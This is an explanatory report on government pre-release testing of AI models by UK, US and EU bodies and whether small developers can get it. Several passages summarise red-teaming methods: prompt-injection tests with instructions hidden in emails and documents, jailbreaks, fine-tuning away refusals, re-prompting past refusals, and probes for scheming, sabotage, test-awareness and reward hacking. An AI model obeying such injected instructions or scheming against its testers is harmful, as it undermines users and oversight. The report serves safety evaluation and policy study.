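# Can startups and academic labs get their AI models tested by government institutes before release?

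## What is government pre-release testing, and why does it matter to small developers?

In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model before the public can use or download it. Official documents also use the term "pre-deployment evaluation". The United Kingdom runs these tests through its AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which took a new name in late 2026. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and has the legal power to evaluate them.

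Almost all known agreements for government pre-release testing are with a few very large companies. Startups, universities, nonprofits and volunteers also train or adapt models, and many release them for anyone to download. It is much less clear whether these developers can get the same testing.

### What happens in a test

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the procedure in detail. Before the testers have the model, they write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft report, and have reviewers approve them, so that testing can begin at once if the release is close.

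The developer then gives the testers access. AISI wants two versions of the model: the one the public will get, and one trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to switch filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). CAISI works in a similar way. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in its May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. They do this because a refusal hides what a model can do, and a determined user may find a way around it.

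AISI starts with automated question sets because they are quick. It puts hundreds of questions to the model, and a second AI model marks the answers against rubrics that subject experts wrote. Human experts also score some answers to check the automatic marking. In an early exercise, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Question sets test a model broadly, but they do not resemble how people use it, and AISI advises against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

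Expert probing, usually called red-teaming, goes deeper. Specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. Some work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Others start from an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can get toward it. Red-teaming takes far more staff time than a question set, so the experts cover fewer areas and usually go through each scenario only once.

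To test a model's hacking ability, the AI Security Institute (AISI) connects it to software tools and lets it carry out many steps by itself, as an agent. In the simpler exercises, the agent has to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. By July 2026 AISI had 96 short hacking tasks, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The easiest could be done by a technically trained novice, and the hardest needed ten years' experience. AISI also had simulated networks for longer attacks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds on them might still fail against a well-protected company.

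Nobody can safely check whether a model helps to build a biological or chemical weapon by letting it try, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses more indirect methods. Besides question sets, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols. AISI also runs "uplift" studies, in which novices or students attempt a task with the AI model and researchers measure whether it helped them, often by comparing them with people who have only an internet search. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, liken these studies to randomised controlled trials. They are slow to design because the tasks must be harmless in themselves and still reveal something about misuse.

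Few models would go through every stage of testing. Under the pilot scheme AISI described in 2024, the automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they show a jump in a worrying ability, staff add manual work and some red-teaming, which takes one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, perhaps with an uplift study, can take several weeks. AISI called the scheme a work in progress and its "ideal end state", so these figures are closer to targets than to a record of past tests.

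The institute then reports back to the developer, if possible before the release. A report might describe specific attacks that got past the safeguards, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The AI Safety Institute does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate and does not aim to declare any system safe. Ilott and Leung write that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. Some results also stay secret because they contain sensitive material. A startup would therefore not get a government seal of approval to show its customers, however well its model did in testing.

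### The three institutes

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023. The government made the taskforce a permanent institute that November, around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). The institute is part of that department. Its first stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Companies at the summit agreed that governments should test their models before release, and in early 2024 the institute reported that it had begun to do so. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and now says its purpose is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has never been a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation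 for early access to models. That cooperation can lapse. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

CAISI also dates from November 2023. The United States announced it at the same summit under the name US AI Safety Institute, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards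 for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, because it is better known.

CAISI's stated role, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements it announced in May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its position has since become less settled. According to an Associated Press story from November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent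 director and had stopped publishing its research, and the government had recently asked its officials to report informally to the White House.

The EU AI Office is a different kind of body because it enforces a law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology. Its stated mission is to support the development and adoption of trustworthy AI while protecting people against the risks of AI (European Commission, *European AI Office*). It has a unit for AI safety, and the founding decision also requires it to work with the startup community and set up a forum with open-source developers.

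The Commission announced that the Office would enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, including before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The decision that founded the Office makes these evaluations part of investigating possible infringements. A small developer therefore has less reason to want one than to want the tests AISI and CAISI run by agreement.

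### Why an open release cannot be undone

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the largest companies let people use their best models over the internet but keep the weights private. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or modify the model.

After release, a company that hosts its own model can still watch for misuse, ban users, improve a filter when someone finds a way around it, or take the model offline. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options, as the AI Security Institute explains, because people can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines. Stopping further downloads may slow the spread, and a safer replacement may make the old version less attractive, but neither removes the copies people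 already have.

Safeguards built into an open model offer limited protection too. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from August 2025, reports that a user needs only minutes and a few dozen examples to undo current methods of training a model to resist tampering. When the institute later tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers simply asked again a few times.

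This is why the timing of a test matters more for open models. A test after release can warn network defenders, and both AISI and CAISI examine open-weight models that are already public. But only a test before release can change what people download, because the developer could still hold the weights back, offer the model through a controlled service first, or remove a dangerous ability. Such a test isn't worth much unless the testers modify the model themselves. AISI recommends that testers get full access to the weights and train the model further to bring out the worst it can do, since some users will try the same thing.

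Even then, a late warning may be hard to act on. The most promising safeguard in AISI's 2025 account is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which can be more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. A developer with a finished model would have to retrain it to benefit, which a small lab may not be able to afford. However, in October 2026 the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

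This doesn't mean every open model needs a government test. Open weights let people run a model privately and adapt it, and some safety research depends on them. A general-purpose model weaker than those already available for download also gives attackers little they don't already have. The strongest open-weight models AISI had tested by July 2026 came from well-resourced Chinese companies, and they performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Most small developers' models are far less capable.

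The harder cases are specialised models, such as those for biology, and altered copies of strong general models. AISI chooses what to test partly by the computing power used in training and partly by how widely people will be able to use the model. A small developer's open-weight model would rank low on the first measure but high on the second. AISI has acknowledged that using these measures to look for the most capable general models could miss other systems that pose a risk.

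### Four kinds of small developer

A small lab can run some tests itself, since AISI has published its testing software, Inspect, and dozens of ready-made evaluations. But it usually lacks specialists in weapons and cyberattacks who can interpret a worrying result, and classified knowledge of real threats. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these depend on very sensitive information.

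"Small developer" here means anyone outside the few largest AI companies who trains or adapts models. These organisations vary widely. The largest are startups with billions in funding, such as Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models and raised €1.7 billion in a single round in September 2025. Mistral is small only compared with companies like Google or OpenAI. It can employ its own safety staff and lawyers, and an institute that wanted to test its models could easily find someone there to contact.

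Startups without such funding, such as Arcee AI, a US company that trains and releases the open-weight Trinity models, are in a weaker position. A few weeks' delay or lending a few engineers to the testers is a significant burden for them.

University and nonprofit labs often publish everything so that other researchers can check and reuse their work. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, carried out the research on filtering training data with AISI and the University of Oxford. So an academic group can work closely with an institute, though joint research on a safeguard is not the same as a test of the group's next release.

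Volunteers who adapt existing models are the hardest group to fit into any testing scheme. For his Dolphin series, for example, the engineer Eric Hartford retrained other developers' open-weight models on data from which he had removed examples of refusals. Even if an institute has tested the original model, the results may not hold for the altered one. In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed fine-tuning for specific domains among the changes that could justify a new test. A volunteer can make such a change at home and upload the result the same day, with no company, contract or release schedule for an institute to work with.

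## Which developers have been tested before release?

The US government has announced pre-release testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all among the largest AI developers. Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, two well-funded startups that published open-weight models in 2026, named private organisations as their outside testers. CAISI has also evaluated open-weight models from China, but only after their release.

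### Government agreements and tests

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made the first two US agreements to give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. That November, the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December they published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that the American institute had evaluated "a version of the o1 model", so the testers may not have had exactly the model that was released to the public. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists both institutes as part of the company's existing testing process.

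On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover evaluations before and after release, as well as joint research. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes. According to NIST, the agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but they are probably OpenAI and Anthropic.

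The table lists these agreements and tests, with the institutes under the abbreviations used today.

| Developer | Institute | Date | Agreement or single test | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | August 2024 | Agreement | No model named |
| Anthropic | CAISI | August 2024 | Agreement | No model named |
| Anthropic | CAISI and AISI | November 2024 | Single test (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Closed |
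| OpenAI | CAISI and AISI | December 2024 | Single test (o1) | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | CAISI | May 2026 | Agreement | No model named |
| Microsoft | CAISI | May 2026 | Agreement | No model named |
| xAI | CAISI | May 2026 | Agreement | No model named |

The announcements name companies, not models, so they don't show whether the agreements cover open-weight releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly sell access to models they keep on their own servers, but OpenAI and Google also offer open models (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). An institute might therefore test an open model under one of these agreements, though both individual tests in the table were of closed models.

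The table lists only some of the tests done by the American and British institutes, so it doesn't show whether any startup, university or nonprofit has had a model tested by a government before release. Plausible candidates include Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere, the American nonprofit Ai2 and the Swiss institutions that built the open model Apertus. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have their own institutes, which may be more interested in a local developer than AISI or CAISI would be.

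### Inkling: four private testers

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. Inkling takes in text, images and audio, and its weights are free to download. The company published an unusually clear account of who had tested it. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, four outside organisations had early access:

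- Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, probed for general misuse that would break Thinking Machines' own rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
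- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming, sabotage and recognising when it is being tested.

FAR.AI's part is closest to what CAISI does. Inkling's developer reported only a joint finding for all four organisations. The testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow. Where safeguards were more relevant, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how long each organisation had to test the model, how hard it tried or how close the model came to a worrying result.

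Thinking Machines also ran its own tests. The most useful one for an open release was a fine-tuning study, in which the company trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and cyberattacks. These versions gave no new help with either and stayed comparable to existing open models. AISI asks developers for the same kind of model, but Thinking Machines ran this study itself, so this part of the evidence depends on how well the company trained and tested these worst-case versions.

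All these results are relative to what people could already download. The company acknowledged that this comparison was not enough by itself and said it had also considered whether Inkling's accessibility or ease of customisation could make harmful abilities easier to use. Hardware is one limit on access, because even the compact version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which in practice means several high-end chips. Two weeks later the company released Inkling-Small, whose compact version can run on a single Nvidia B300 chip, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

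Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions external testing and external red-teaming but doesn't name the testers or indicate any government role. It reports that Inkling occasionally complies with harmful requests when users present them as role-play or ask indirectly. The company recommends that developers add filters around the model.

In its longer account, Thinking Machines credits the UK institute only for research on filtering dangerous material out of training data, for which it also credits Anthropic and EleutherAI. A government institute could still have tested Inkling before release. But Thinking Machines lists its testers by name, and would have good reason to include a government one unless the two had agreed to keep the test confidential.

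### Beam: what Reflection AI disclosed

Reflection AI, a New York startup founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, was valued at $25 billion by April 2026. In May it agreed to supply its models to the US Department of Energy and Department of War, as Forlini reported. It had money and government contacts before it released anything. But a supply contract is not a safety test, and Reflection's public account of its outside testing focuses on private companies.

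Reflection unveiled its first open-weight model, Beam, on October 5. Red-teaming was still going on, and selected users could try an early version through a waitlist (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Reflection released the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on October 16 (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). It also published tools for customising Beam and for measuring how the changes affect its safeguards.

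Reflection released Beam's weights eleven days after announcing the model. On the timetable AISI set out in 2024, this would be enough time for automated tests and perhaps a short report. For full red-teaming, an institute would have needed access before the announcement. Commercial pressure would also have made a delay harder to accept. According to Marshall (2026), *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Meta had released a larger open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, one day before Beam's weights came out.

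The contents page of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the outside tests and names no government body. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested how well Beam withstood attacks, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. It also ran a public bug bounty on prompt injection and a test of reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. Irregular, which specialises in AI and cybersecurity, independently evaluated Beam's hacking ability. The page lists external red-teaming as a separate entry.

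Most of Gray Swan's work is about whether Beam is safe for the people and companies that use it. Irregular's evaluation is closer to what a government institute would examine, which is whether someone with the model's weights could use them to do serious harm. The headings don't list an outside test on biological or chemical weapons, although the external red-teaming may have included one.

Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in all four areas of its own safety framework: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially expand threats, compared with similar open-weight models. As with Inkling, the baseline is models that people can already download. For the cyberattack rating, Reflection AI also counted the benefits of an open release to defenders.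 An outside evaluator who measured the same abilities might weigh those benefits differently.

The cyber rating was based partly on 50 hacking challenges that Irregular wrote and keeps private so that the answers can't end up in models' training data. Reflection ran the challenges itself. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and some of the 14 hard ones, but not the one expert challenge. The best two models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Reflection concluded that Beam could assist with standard attacks but could not carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish.

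These scores may understate what the model can do. Reflection connected the model to its own general-purpose software, which it had not tuned for cybersecurity, and acknowledged that better software could raise the scores materially. It judged the gap between medium and hard challenges too large for this to change the overall conclusion. Institutes put so much effort into getting a model's best performance because an attacker would have plenty of time to improve the setup.

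Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that Reflection had planned to release its safety results alongside Beam's weights. The technical report dates from November, so the detailed results seem to have come out after the weights. Independent researchers could then examine the evidence, but too late to argue for holding Beam back.

Reflection may also have been a low priority for an institute that looks for the most capable models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Beam ranked 11th among the 12 open-weight models on an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. If AISI or CAISI can test only a few open models, it would probably test several others first.

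Black Forest Labs (2026), a German startup that makes image generators, also used private testing. It worked with a firm called Cinder on red-teaming before each of the five open-weight releases in its FLUX.2 family. CAISI focuses on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which have little to do with the usual harms from generated images. A private firm may therefore suit a developer like this better than the US institute, even if both are available.

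### GLM-5.2: a government test after release

Government institutes can also test open-weight models without a request from the developer. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, about three weeks later, but it gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so CAISI must have finished this version at least a month after the release. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers, so they needed no contract with Z.ai and sent no requests to its systems.

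CAISI measured general ability in mathematics, science and software engineering, then hacking ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards. To check its setup, it first reproduced some of Z.ai's published results. It then used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models into a single scale of overall ability. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. CAISI made a separate scale for hacking.

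GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off the companies' external filters for the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

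GLM-5.2 did fairly well in CAISI's hijacking tests. CAISI gave the model ordinary office tasks and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were more mixed. It refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around refusals. But it never refused in 10 tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously malicious reason. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did.

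CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in refusals, so its safeguard results show only how easy the model is to misuse through prompting. Thinking Machines went further with Inkling by running a fine-tuning study. That study was not independent, but it gives better evidence of the most harm an altered copy could do.

People already had copies of GLM-5.2 by the time CAISI reported, so the findings could not change the release. Z.ai could have strengthened the model's refusals on hacking and biology before June 16, but after that it could use the findings only in a later model, such as GLM-5.3, which it released in August.

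The assessment was still useful to others. Businesses could compare the model's security with that of its rivals, and network defenders could see roughly how strong freely available hacking tools had become. It also helps in judging later claims that a new model adds no risk beyond existing open models, since the new model has to be compared with the strongest one already available. GLM-5.2 had been available for a month when Thinking Machines released Inkling, and for four months when Reflection published Beam's weights. Each new open model can make the next release look less risky by comparison, even if nobody could test the earlier model before it came out.

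### What may be missing from the record

Much government testing is not public. CAISI has published reports on only some of its more than 40 evaluations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the details of its May agreements, so outsiders don't know how early the companies must provide a model or whether they can refuse a particular test. An announced agreement means that an institute may test a company's models, but the institute may not have tested every model released since.

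Private testing has similar gaps. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that confidentiality and publication terms govern the company's work with outside testers. Other developers may have similar contracts, and a tester that finds something dangerous may have good reason not to publish the details.

An institute could have tested a startup's or university's model without telling anyone. A small developer might want to keep an unfinished product secret, and an institute might not want to reveal which abilities worried it. But most startups would benefit greatly from announcing that government experts had examined their model, even without an official endorsement. If a developer says little about its safety work, the lack of a known test is weak evidence that no test took place. The evidence is stronger for Inkling, since Thinking Machines named all four of its outside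 testers.

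## Can a small developer get a test in the United States?

A small developer can ask for a test in the United States, but it has no right to one, and there appears to be no public way to apply. It could seek a voluntary testing agreement with CAISI or try the separate review process that President Trump ordered in June 2026. That process is for models with advanced hacking ability, and the rules the White House finished in August reportedly exclude open-weight models.

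### A testing agreement with CAISI

NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact for testing and sets no minimum size for the developers CAISI works with, so the description covers even a five-person startup. A university that gives its model away fits less clearly, though CAISI might still be interested if the model could affect national security.

CAISI doesn't appear to have an application form, published criteria for choosing developers or a deadline for replying. A small developer would have to write to the center and explain why its model should be tested. Citing a specific concern would probably help, such as early results suggesting that the model finds software flaws other open models miss. A general request for a safety check would be less persuasive, since CAISI concentrates on threats to national security.

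The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding, which describe how two parties intend to work together and usually create few binding duties. They gave the government ongoing access to major new models, an arrangement that suits a company releasing several a year. A university lab with one model to release would need a narrower agreement, and it has no recent example to work from because the May 2026 terms are undisclosed.

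Many large developers have no announced agreement either. The 2024 agreements did not include all frontier AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Meta and Nvidia are not among the five companies with agreements announced by May 2026. CAISI doesn't publish the requests it turns down, so outsiders can't tell whether it has refused small developers or few have asked.

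CAISI's lack of a permanent director also makes a quick answer less likely. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has told the center to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to Value The Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. Without those reports, a small developer has even less information about which models interest the center.

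### The steps in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order is mostly about cybersecurity. Section 3 told several departments to design a voluntary review process with AI developers within 60 days. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

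1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with a classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold they have set.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government networks, decides whether the model qualifies. The director first consults other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.
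4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order does not limit these steps to large companies or closed models. A startup or university could in principle ask whether its model qualifies, and even a negative answer might be useful, because officials would have to assess the model's hacking ability first. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government decides whether to share them.

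However, the benchmark covers only hacking. The ability to help someone design a dangerous virus would not qualify a model, so specialised biology models are left out, though CAISI could still test one by agreement.

Developers also can't easily judge their chances because the benchmark is classified. A lab can run public hacking tests and compare its model with others, but it can't see the government's questions or the score it would need. The Congressional Research Service observed in July that the order does not define a covered frontier model. A developer would therefore have to ask the government whether the process applies to it.

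The final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). NIST's director is only consulted on setting up the process. In August the White House was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

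The 30-day limit on the government's access covers only part of a developer's wait. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies, and the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, it first gave the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. News that the government had approved a broad launch came on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If a similar 12-day period followed a full 30-day review, a developer would wait about six weeks, plus the time taken to decide whether the model qualified.

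### Voluntary for both sides

The order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so it doesn't require a small developer to get permission before releasing one. According to the White House text, the order also creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government, so a university can't use it to force officials to carry out a test if they ignore its request.

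Some critics doubt that the process is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it a licensing system in practice. Its main evidence is that on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, and the government did not fully lift the controls until June 30. The think tank argues that the department's action was an implicit threat to every other frontier developer, and that OpenAI had that threat in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

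Industry executives also told the Wall Street Journal they thought skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model (Ramkumar 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). But when Trump signed the order, the White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about which models the NSA director will select.

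The June events are good evidence that a leading company would find it hard to refuse a government test. They are much weaker evidence about small developers, because they involved two of the most capable models in the world. A startup with a weaker model is unlikely to face that pressure. It is more likely to want a test and find that the government isn't interested.

### Who was left out in August

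The White House finished the detailed rules, usually called the framework, around August 1. On August 4 it went through them with staff from leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It did not publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. People briefed on the framework said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The June order doesn't require a model to be closed-source. That requirement appears to have been added while officials and companies were working out the details.

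The definition leaves out most small developers. Those that publish their weights fail the first condition, and those that keep their models closed will usually fail the second. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. People familiar with the matter told Ramkumar that the rules would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to take part. A university lab will almost certainly fall short of "state-of-the-art" if a company as large as SpaceX can.

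xAI's case also shows that the two kinds of access are separate. It signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, three months before people briefed on the framework suggested that its parent company might fall outside it. A developer that doesn't qualify under the executive order can still have an agreement with CAISI.

Companies that were not at the August meeting had a more basic problem, because only companies taking part in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Afterward, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that such companies would stay away because they knew too little. A startup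 would have to commit time and legal advice to the process without knowing whether it was eligible or what it would have to do.

Small developers disagree about whether being left out hurts them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that customers would choose closed models that seemed "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

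The fear about customers is plausible, because a hospital or bank choosing between two models may mistake a government review of one for an endorsement of its safety. But there is no public evidence so far that the framework has moved business away from open models, and many buyers may care more about price and being able to run a model privately.

### The exemption for open models

Officials seem to have had doubts about the open-model exemption from the start. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering whether to add open-weight models. On August 12 an official told WIRED that the administration would add open models that reached the frontier.

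One argument for the exemption was economic. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the administration wanted to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States lost ground to China. Open models are usually cheaper to use, and at the time they were still less capable than the best closed American models. A review of up to 30 days could slow American developers of open models while their Chinese competitors kept releasing models without one.

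Security, however, is a reason to test open models. Campus Technology noted that the distinction between open and closed models would become harder to defend if open models approached the hacking ability of the best closed ones. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind. Nobody can recall an open release, so if officials have time to test only one of two equally capable models, there is a strong case for choosing the open one.

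The administration doesn't appear to have announced that the change to the exemption has taken effect. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials could have changed the rule privately, so without a published text, a developer of open models can't tell whether the August exemption still applies.

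The change would probably help few small developers. The official was talking about frontier-level open models, which usually come from companies with a lot of money and computing power. Reflection AI might be able to argue that a model stronger than Beam qualifies. A volunteer's altered copy of a strong open model might be nearly as capable as the original and have fewer safeguards, but nobody has explained whether the volunteer would count as a developer who could submit it.

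Because this framework is voluntary, exempting open models didn't free their developers from any duty, and it may have taken away a chance to have the government test their models. Axios also reported that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are public. That protects their developers from one kind of interference but doesn't get them a test.

### The attempt to make the rules public

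On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues the federal government, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It sued on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the June order made only the benchmark secret. The order did not require the government to classify the 30-day access period or the way it chooses trusted partners. The memorandum also quoted a White House official who had suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified but that the government had no obligation to share it with everyone.

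A startup founder supported the lawsuit with a sworn statement. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which builds software for lawyers on other companies' AI models. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes how he lost access to Fable 5 without warning for 18 days in June, while he was working on four large projects. Rothrock argued that a business can plan around strict rules if it can read them, and that secret rules give an advantage to the companies that know them.

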